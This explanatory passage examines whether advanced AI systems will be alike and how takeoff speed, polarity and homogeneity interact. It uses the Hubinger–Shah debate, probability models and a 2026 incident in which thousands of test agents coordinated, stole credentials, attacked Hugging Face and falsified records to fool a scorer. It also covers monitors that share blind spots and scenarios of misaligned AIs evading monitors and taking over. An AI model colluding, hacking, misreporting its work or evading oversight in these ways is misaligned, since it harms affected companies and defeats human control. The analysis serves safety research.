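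Evaluators could separate these explanations by giving both companies' models the same test, in which the instructions clearly put a simulated outside system off limits. If both sets of models broke into it about equally often, that would suggest a shared disposition. If they broke in only when the instructions were unclear, the design of the original tests would be the better explanation. Evaluators would also need to know how many tests had passed without incident, because a few break-ins among thousands of tests would be much weaker evidence of a common flaw than the same number among a few dozen.

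## What follows if most advanced AI systems are alike?

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned AI. If their failures are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one system is misaligned and a 0.03% chance that all five are. If the systems are so alike that they succeed or fail together, both chances are 20%. Similarity therefore lowers the chance that at least one system is misaligned and greatly raises the chance that all of them are, while the average number of misaligned systems stays at one.

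The table adds two cases in between. In each case, all five systems share the same fate with some probability, and otherwise they fail independently. That probability equals the correlation between any two systems' failures.

| Correlation | At least one misaligned | Some aligned, some misaligned | Three or more misaligned | All five misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
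| 0.1 | 63% | 60% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 34% | 13% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes total failure more than 60 times as likely as it would be with independent systems.

Whether similar or independent systems are safer depends on how many have to be aligned to avoid a catastrophe, as in the comparison between one dominant AI and several. Similar systems are safer if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, and independent systems are safer if one aligned AI is enough to prevent it. Independent systems are also safer if the outcome depends on the majority, as long as each system is more likely than not to be aligned. If each of five systems instead had a 60% chance of being misaligned, the chance of a misaligned majority would be 68% for independent systems and 60% for identical ones.

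Hubinger drew four conclusions from homogeneity: aligned and misaligned AIs would rarely exist at the same time, AIs would cooperate easily, people would probably get no warning of deception, and the alignment of the first advanced system would be critical. Shah disputed parts of all four.

### Would aligned and misaligned systems exist side by side?

If all advanced AIs are about equally aligned, people with aligned AIs are unlikely to face a struggle against misaligned ones. But this requires a very strong correlation between the AIs' alignment. In the model above, the chance of a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs falls below 5% only if the correlation is above about 0.93. Researchers have measured correlations of 0.12 to 0.90 between leading models' errors, but models' errors may be more or less alike than their goals.

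One commenter asked why a second developer wouldn't skip the alignment work if its system worked well enough without it. Hubinger answered that every developer would want an aligned system, and copying a method somebody had already used would be the easiest and safest way to get one. This is plausible if the method is public. If a company keeps its training secret, its rivals have less to copy and might reproduce its system's abilities but not its alignment.

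Hubinger also thought homogeneity would remove some threats to what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that people with aligned AIs can copy any strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence, so if they start with most of the world's resources, they can keep them. Shah objected that homogeneity would only make the assumption irrelevant, not truer, since nobody would be using an aligned AI to compete against a misaligned one.

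Hubinger replied that he understood the assumption as a claim about a single AI, namely that it can pursue what people value as effectively as it could pursue anything else. An AI might be much better at raising a company's revenue than at improving its employees' lives, because revenue is easier to measure. That problem could affect every AI equally, and having no misaligned competitors wouldn't solve it.

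### Would similar systems cooperate?

Hubinger expected similar AIs to cooperate easily because they would have nearly the same structure and perhaps the same weights. He therefore thought it relatively unlikely that AIs would cause disasters by failing to coordinate or reach a bargain.

Shah replied that people are also very similar to one another and still fight. He thought AIs might differ more than people do, because people grow up in broadly similar surroundings while developers train AIs for completely different tasks.

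Even exact copies of an AI can have conflicting interests. Suppose two neighbours disagree about where their boundary lies, and each hires a copy of the same AI lawyer. If each copy wants its own client to win, the copies want incompatible outcomes despite having the same weights. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them.

Hubinger accepted that aligned AIs would have indexical preferences, since their users do. He was more worried about people having to bargain with a misaligned AI, which might carry out threats that no person would. He thought this wouldn't happen, because aligned and misaligned AIs wouldn't exist at the same time. His confidence that AIs would avoid the worst conflicts therefore depends partly on their alignment being so strongly correlated that either all of them are aligned or none are.

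Another commenter thought similarity could help or hurt. Similar AIs might find it easier to verify one another's claims and trust one another's promises. But threats would become more credible too, which might tempt an AI to make more of them. Owners could also tune their copies to favour them in bargaining, and the copies might then disagree about what was fair.

Cooperation between AIs is good for people if the AIs are aligned. If they aren't, it could help them act against people together.

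### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work on its own task in an isolated environment. Some found traces of other agents on a server that supplied software to all the agents, and began leaving messages there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, draws on about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

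Most of these agents were copies of one another. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident mainly to the research model, which it says was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents shared notes, software, stolen login credentials and ideas for getting a passing score. Many had tasks that appeared impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents led projects and assigned work to others. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the other agents.

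METR estimates that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined it. Agents also seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense without more context. METR suggests they may have had that context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is some evidence for Hubinger's view that similarity makes cooperation easier.

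But the agents didn't always cooperate smoothly. They made rules for managing shared files and often followed them sensibly, but some ignored requests to leave files alone, and some overwrote one another's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when none answered. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

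The agents also made different choices. At least one recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The agents had identical weights, but they could behave differently because each had its own task and had seen different messages.

The agents may have cooperated mainly because of their training rather than their similarity. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. It also found that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication. Models from different companies might behave the same way if their developers trained them similarly. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement suggests that agents don't need the same weights to cooperate, although both models came from OpenAI.

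The incident doesn't test Shah's point about conflicting interests. Nearly all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test, and a trick that one discovered could help hundreds of others. For a better test, researchers could assign copies of one model to rival clients competing for a single prize, then repeat the experiment with models from different developers. If the copies colluded against their clients more often than the models from different developers did, that would be evidence that similarity itself was the cause.

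### Would people get a warning?

A warning shot is a limited failure that shows people a danger before it becomes irreversible. Hubinger thought homogeneity would make a warning shot from deceptive AI unlikely. If training failed to reveal that the first advanced AI was deceptive, nearly all deployed AIs might be deceptive in the same way. They could wait until they were strong enough to turn on people together. In a more varied world, a deceptive AI might act too early for fear that an AI with other goals would act first.

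Shah thought this argument required a sudden jump in what AIs could do as a group, from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. He listed five ways a warning could arise and argued that homogeneity made only the fifth less likely.

| How a warning could come about | Hubinger's view of the effect of homogeneity |
|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad that shows how more capable versions would behave | Unsure, but this wouldn't demonstrate a deceptive AI |
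| A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and they catch it | Less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle |
| A misaligned AI attempts a plan that will probably fail because developers are about to replace it | Less likely, because its replacement would probably have similar goals |
| A person shows convincingly that an AI is misaligned | No real effect, but he wouldn't call this a warning shot, because the AI hasn't caused any harm |
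| Another AI shows convincingly that an AI is misaligned | Less likely, as Shah agreed |

Hubinger and Shah were partly using the term differently. Hubinger meant cases where an AI in actual use caused obvious harm while trying to avoid detection. Shah also counted laboratory results that could persuade experts, such as an AI that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. Warnings are much more common by Shah's definition, but they may not persuade anyone who isn't already paying attention.

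Another commenter argued, much as Yudkowsky did, that people might get no warning even if AI improved gradually. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. If AIs learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they can take over, their first attempt may succeed.

Shah agreed that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but he expected smaller deceptions to come first. People lie to one another for minor gains, and he saw no reason why AIs would use deception only to take over the world. Assuming no sudden jump, and that people hadn't solved the problem by the time AIs could do the damage in question, he gave a 90% chance of a warning comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, a 60% chance of one that did major damage and made huge news, and a 20% chance of a failed takeover.

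The Hugging Face attack was a warning of at least the first kind, since a person who broke into a company's computers would be committing a crime. Nearly all the agents behind it were copies of one model, so similarity doesn't always prevent visible failures. The attack fits Shah's second route best, because the agents tried to cheat and people found out.

It is weaker evidence about the deception that worried Hubinger. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, and METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. They had worked out the expected answers to their tasks but mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had found them. Because they were trying to pass an immediate test, they had little reason to keep up a deception for years. An AI with a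 long-term goal might behave very differently.

Hubinger had also argued that if an AI couldn't hide its deception, developers would notice during training and not deploy it. OpenAI never released the research model, but the model did harm while the company was testing it. Developers therefore need to catch misalignment before they run thousands of copies internally, not just before they sell access.

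They also have to act on what they find. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had been leaving unauthorised messages since May, and that an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they advised that the test could continue.

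In early July the agents overloaded the server, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents began building a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't realised how significant the messages were.

This history supports the worry that minor warnings don't make people much more careful. The larger incident had more effect, since OpenAI shut down the research model and temporarily paused other training. But nobody can count on the next misaligned system causing enough harm to get attention without doing irreversible damage.

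In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the attack, gives her personal view that it was a major warning shot and might be the last clear one. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She expects leading agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge within about six months. Those copies could then recruit more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

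She writes that the attack feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. There is no established scale for that distance, so her estimate mainly conveys how alarmed she is. Her argument that later groups could hide better is stronger, because agents had already developed ways to falsify records that people might read. But later groups would also need a reason to hide from people, and the incident doesn't show how likely they are to have one.

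### How much depends on the first system?

Hubinger also concluded that the first advanced AI must be aligned when developers build it, even if takeoff is slow. Other developers will copy it, and it may help build its successors, so any flaw could spread to all of these systems.

Shah replied that this follows only if systems stay alike over time. If developers can find and correct mistakes, later systems will be better aligned than the first. Hubinger thought that many organisations would copy a method even after it had shown safety problems, and that correction would fail if deceptive AIs could wait and act together.

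Suppose the first system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and developers then build five more generations. If they have a 50% chance of finding and removing a misalignment in each generation, the chance that the first system is misaligned and the flaw survives all five is about 0.6%. If the flaw is well hidden and they have a 5% chance each time, that figure rises to about 15%. The first system's alignment therefore matters much more if later developers are unlikely to notice a flaw.

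A commenter pointed out that there may be no clear "first advanced AI" if progress is gradual. In that case, alignment would become more important with each generation, as AIs did more of the work of building their successors and flaws became harder to remove.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some support to both Hubinger and Shah. Cheating and unauthorised probing became more common during training that contributed to the research model, partly because they sometimes earned rewards. By late July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It evidently thought related models might share the problem, but it could still withdraw them all. Withdrawing them would be much harder if they belonged to dozens of companies and ran hospitals and power grids.

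### What diversity buys and what it costs

The main benefit of diversity is that one system can catch another's mistakes. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor also misses 10% and its errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 10% if the second monitor is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes.

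METR's investigation shows why similarity between AI systems matters. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in a few days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. These analyst agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under a harmless description. The analyst reviewing it did not plainly call this deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the agent's actions.

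METR found no specific case of an analyst lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed one. A model from another company might have been less sympathetic to the agents, or might have had the same weakness. Investigators could find out by giving both models transcripts that people had already examined carefully. However, this would require OpenAI to let a rival's model read confidential information about how OpenAI trains its models.

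Diversity also lets customers switch to another company's models when a flaw affects only one company's, while that company repairs them. But each different system needs its own safety research, and a repair that works on one may not work on another. Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, their errors are independent, and people review everything that either monitor flags, they will have to review nearly 10% of harmless actions.

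Requiring developers to use different training methods would have another drawback if some methods were worse than others. Suppose the best known method has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI and every alternative has a 30% chance. If five developers all use the best method and their systems succeed or fail together, there is a 10% chance that all five systems are misaligned. If one developer uses the best method and the others use four independent alternatives, that chance falls below 0.1%, but the chance that at least one system is misaligned rises from 10% to 78%. The requirement would therefore make a catastrophe much more likely if one misaligned system were enough to cause it.

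Developers could avoid much of this risk by diversifying their monitors rather than their most powerful systems. Every developer could train its main AI by the safest known method, then have it checked by several weaker models with different training and no power to act on their own. A faulty monitor might miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but it would be much less able than a faulty main AI to carry out an attack itself. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security task, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. Such controls would have to be independent in practice, though, and using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that.

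## How do speed, polarity and homogeneity depend on one another?

Speed, polarity and homogeneity can influence one another, though none of them determines the others. For example, a developer that is a year ahead of its rivals has time to train several independent monitors, while one that is a week ahead may not. How much a week's lead matters depends on how fast AI is progressing.

### A map of the influences

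*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sets out many of these influences in a diagram, as part of a larger project to model the risks of advanced AI. The diagram has four outputs: whether AI capability jumps at or near human level, whether an intelligence explosion follows, how fast the economy grows once human-level AI is a mature technology, and whether capability ends up spread across many comparable systems or concentrated in a few.

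The inputs include what kind of AI first reaches human level, when it does so, and whether there is a hardware overhang by then. Others are general questions about intelligence, such as how hard it is to improve an AI that is already about as capable as a person, and whether further improvements become much harder. It also matters whether there is a ceiling just above human level, and whether progress depends mainly on intelligence or on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

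An arrow in the diagram means that one thing is evidence about another, but not necessarily a cause of it. For example, if human-level AI turns out to be close, few breakthroughs probably remain, but the arrival date doesn't determine how many remain.

Several inputs affect more than one output. If AI is easy to improve at about human level, fewer breakthroughs probably remain, so the last breakthrough is more likely to cause a jump. The economy would also probably grow faster afterwards, and a leading project would gain more from buying extra chips, which would help it extend its lead. The kind of AI affects both jumps and polarity. If most of the cost of building it comes before the first copy runs, few competitors will be able to enter.

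A fast takeoff and a unipolar one can be correlated because they share causes, even if neither causes the other. If both happen because AI is easy to improve, a law that slowed AI down might do less to keep power spread out than one would expect from the correlation.

In the diagram, speed affects distribution only through intermediate steps, because progress could accelerate equally for everyone. Faster progress can make it harder for latecomers to catch up by imitation. It can also encourage secrecy, since a project that can quickly turn a discovery into better AI has less reason to sell it. And it may let a leader absorb or eliminate its rivals before governments respond. A jump affects distribution more directly, because one project will presumably make the jump first.

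The model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity, which its creators acknowledge is a simplification. In their example, a language model's accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% when developers use ten times as much compute. That gain might be exactly on trend, yet the better model might be able to plan a year ahead instead of a day, and so run a company instead of writing news articles. A developer with a small lead on the test could then have a very large lead in power.

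### How polarity affects speed

The diagram leaves out the effect of polarity on speed. Suppose three companies each have 100,000 AI researchers and keep all their discoveries secret. If they merge, all 300,000 can work on one project. With λ = 0.6, the allowance for duplicated effort used earlier, the merged project would progress about 1.9 times as fast as each company did alone. If the companies had already been publishing everything, the merger would speed up progress much less.

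Competition can also increase speed, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to hurry. A merger lets a project go faster but may remove its reason to do so. If all serious competitors join, the project can slow down without fear of losing. But if one country merges its companies while another country's project stays independent, the merged project is faster and still has a rival. The other country may respond by merging its own companies.

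Speed and competition can reinforce each other. As progress accelerates, a month's lead is worth more, so developers have more reason to race, and racing makes progress even faster.

### Where homogeneity fits in

Some of the diagram's inputs also affect homogeneity, which is not one of its outputs. High training costs limit the number of developers and lead everyone else to license the same few models. As a result, power over AI development may become more concentrated and AI systems more alike in design, even if neither change causes the other.

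A single winner would probably make AI systems more alike, since it could use its best model everywhere and no rival would offer an alternative. But a secure winner could also choose to develop more varied systems. With no rivals, it could put a quarter of its chips into a second line of models for years, which a company in a close race can't easily do.

Copying makes systems more alike and usually spreads power, but it doesn't spread power if the copies work together against their owners. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the *AI 2027* scenario, a misaligned AI arranges for its weights to leak onto public websites, then offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance.

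A fast takeoff can make AI systems more alike in design but less alike in capability. Developers have little time to invent alternatives, so they may copy whatever works. Small delays also produce large differences in capability, so two companies that use identical methods a few months apart could have very unequal systems.

Homogeneity can affect speed in turn. Developers using similar designs can adopt one another's improvements quickly, which speeds up the field. But if their AI researchers tend to have the same ideas, adding more researchers will achieve less.

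### Four pictures of takeoff

The best-known accounts of takeoff combine the dimensions differently, and most of them leave something out.

| | Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | Christiano's gradual takeoff of 2018 | Hanson's economy-wide growth | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling | Output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Faster growth than today's economy | Nine months from the best coder to superintelligence |
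| Discontinuity | Yes | No | Very unlikely for a single AI | No single jump, but steep acceleration |
| Polarity | One AI overpowers everyone | Spread across the economy or a large firm | Many actors, none of which outgrows the rest | Two leading powers, then one merged AI |
| Homogeneity | Unsaid for AIs in general, as one AI decides the outcome | Unsaid | Common standards, with goals unsaid | Mostly copies of one model within each project, with different goals between projects |

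In his 2018 essay, Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. This wording combines speed with polarity, because the fast case starts in a small group by definition. It also allows for a gradual takeoff that happens mostly inside one company. The essay doesn't discuss homogeneity, though Hubinger recalled a conversation in which Christiano also expected AIs to be fairly similar in alignment.

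Hanson's view is the easiest to mistake for a prediction of slow takeoff. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, quotes him as saying that he never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast one AI system could grow compared with "the entire rest of the world". If the economy doubled every month and everyone shared in the growth, Hanson would have been right about polarity, even though the takeoff would be one of the fastest anyone has proposed.

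Of the four accounts, only Yudkowsky's describes a takeoff that is both abrupt and unipolar from the start. The accounts are arguments and stories, not observed takeoffs, so we can't use them to estimate how often the dimensions go together, but they do show that informed people have found several combinations plausible.

### How the dimensions change during *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander, describes a takeoff in enough detail to show how the dimensions change. It centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts 3–9 months ahead of its competitors. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without it. This multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Two new methods help in March, but most of the acceleration comes from each model helping to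 build the next.

The Chinese company DeepCent begins about six months behind. China's government brings the country's best AI researchers together under DeepCent's leadership, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind.

Although the theft shortens DeepCent's delay by two thirds, the gap in capability has grown because OpenBrain makes much more progress in each remaining month. At 1.5 times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals nine months of progress without AI's help. Between June and August 2027, OpenBrain's speed-up rises from 10 to 25 times, so a two-month lead equals nearly three years of such progress.

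Both governments also consider concentrating their resources further. By August, DeepCent has almost all of China's AI compute, about 10% of the world's total. OpenBrain has 20%, and the White House has a plan to raise that to 50% by giving it the data centres of trailing American companies. The plan is a response to competition with China, and it would reduce the number of independent American developers.

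Competition then affects speed through a single vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model. Researchers find evidence that it is working against the company. Some want to stop using it, while others argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give the lead to China, which is two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee in charge votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down. Takeoff speed can therefore differ even when the AI and the rival's lag are the same.

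Copies of one model do most of the work at OpenBrain, with 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March and 300,000 of Agent-4 in September. But OpenBrain also runs older models, and the scenario gives them different goals. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is dishonest where nobody can check its answers, but it isn't plotting against the company, as Agent-4 is. This variety is useful because tests by Agent-3 help reveal what Agent-4 is doing.

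The advantage doesn't last. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests and helps it avoid detection. By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are at work, and the older models can no longer monitor them effectively.

In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, the American and Chinese AIs have different misaligned goals, but neither wants a war. In 2029 they arrange for both countries to replace them with a single system, Consensus-1, which inherits goals from both. This bargain merges the two powers into one and makes the AIs more alike.

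All of this is fiction, and the scenario could have included other events. AI 2027 also says that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. The nine months from the best coder to superintelligence would then become almost four years, giving rivals more time to copy OpenBrain and governments more time to act.

### Does fast mean unipolar, and unipolar mean homogeneous?

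A fast takeoff could produce more than one winner, and a single winner could have more than one kind of AI, although people often assume otherwise.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* but puts two more American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. The three companies make different choices. Elaris Labs at first keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, which makes misbehaviour easier to catch but slows its research. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9% after one of its models causes four deaths in a hospital.

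When evidence emerges against OpenBrain's Agent-4, the government orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other. The results are unclear, but they persuade the White House to shut Agent-4 down, which it can do partly because another American company has a comparable AI. This scenario combines a fast takeoff with several powerful developers and AIs that differ in alignment.

The balance between the American companies does not last, however. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October, and in November the president transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. A fast takeoff would be more likely to stay multipolar if its cause were public. Suppose a university published a method that made AI research a hundred times as productive, and five companies with equal numbers of chips adopted it in the same week. All five would speed up together, and the method would give none of them a lead.

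A unipolar outcome also need not be homogeneous, because the winner may choose to build several kinds of AI. For example, a government running the world's only advanced AI project would have no outside system to expose flaws in its AI. It might therefore train three families of models from different data, with separate teams and methods, and require all three to approve any important action. This would cost more than using one model, and the government might abandon the policy if a rival appeared.

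The usual assumption still has some value despite these exceptions, since each step may be more likely than not. But the uncertainty compounds. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 70% chance of leaving one winner, and such a winner has a 70% chance of using only one kind of AI. A fast takeoff then has a 49% chance of leading to both, so someone who assumes that all three occur together would be preparing for an outcome that is slightly less likely than not, even if takeoff is fast.

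### Preparing for different combinations

If takeoff is fast, unipolar and homogeneous, one laboratory might go from automated research to superintelligence in six months using copies of a single model. A government would have to finish most of its preparations beforehand. It would need inspectors already working in the laboratory, monitors the laboratory hadn't trained, and a settled rule on who could order a halt. Courts and parliaments would need access to the AI from the start.

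If takeoff is slow, multipolar and heterogeneous, thirty developers might spend ten years building many different kinds of AI. Inspectors in one laboratory would miss most of the danger. Governments would need common tests, a system for reporting accidents, and agreements that could survive changes of leadership. They would also have time to find out which rules worked.

The number of developers would also affect which alignment research matters most. A single laboratory with a secure lead could use a safe method that made its AI much slower or more expensive, because customers would have no alternative. With thirty developers, a safe AI would have to compete with carelessly built ones. If safety added 30% to the price, many customers might choose a cheaper system, so researchers would need to make safe methods cheap or governments would need to require them.

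Some preparations for one combination could do harm in the other. A government that expected a very fast takeoff might merge its AI companies so that one team could inspect them all. If takeoff then lasted ten years, the country would have given up independent developers that could have checked one another's work. A government that expected a slow takeoff might rely on annual safety reports, but a six-month takeoff could be over before the next report was due.
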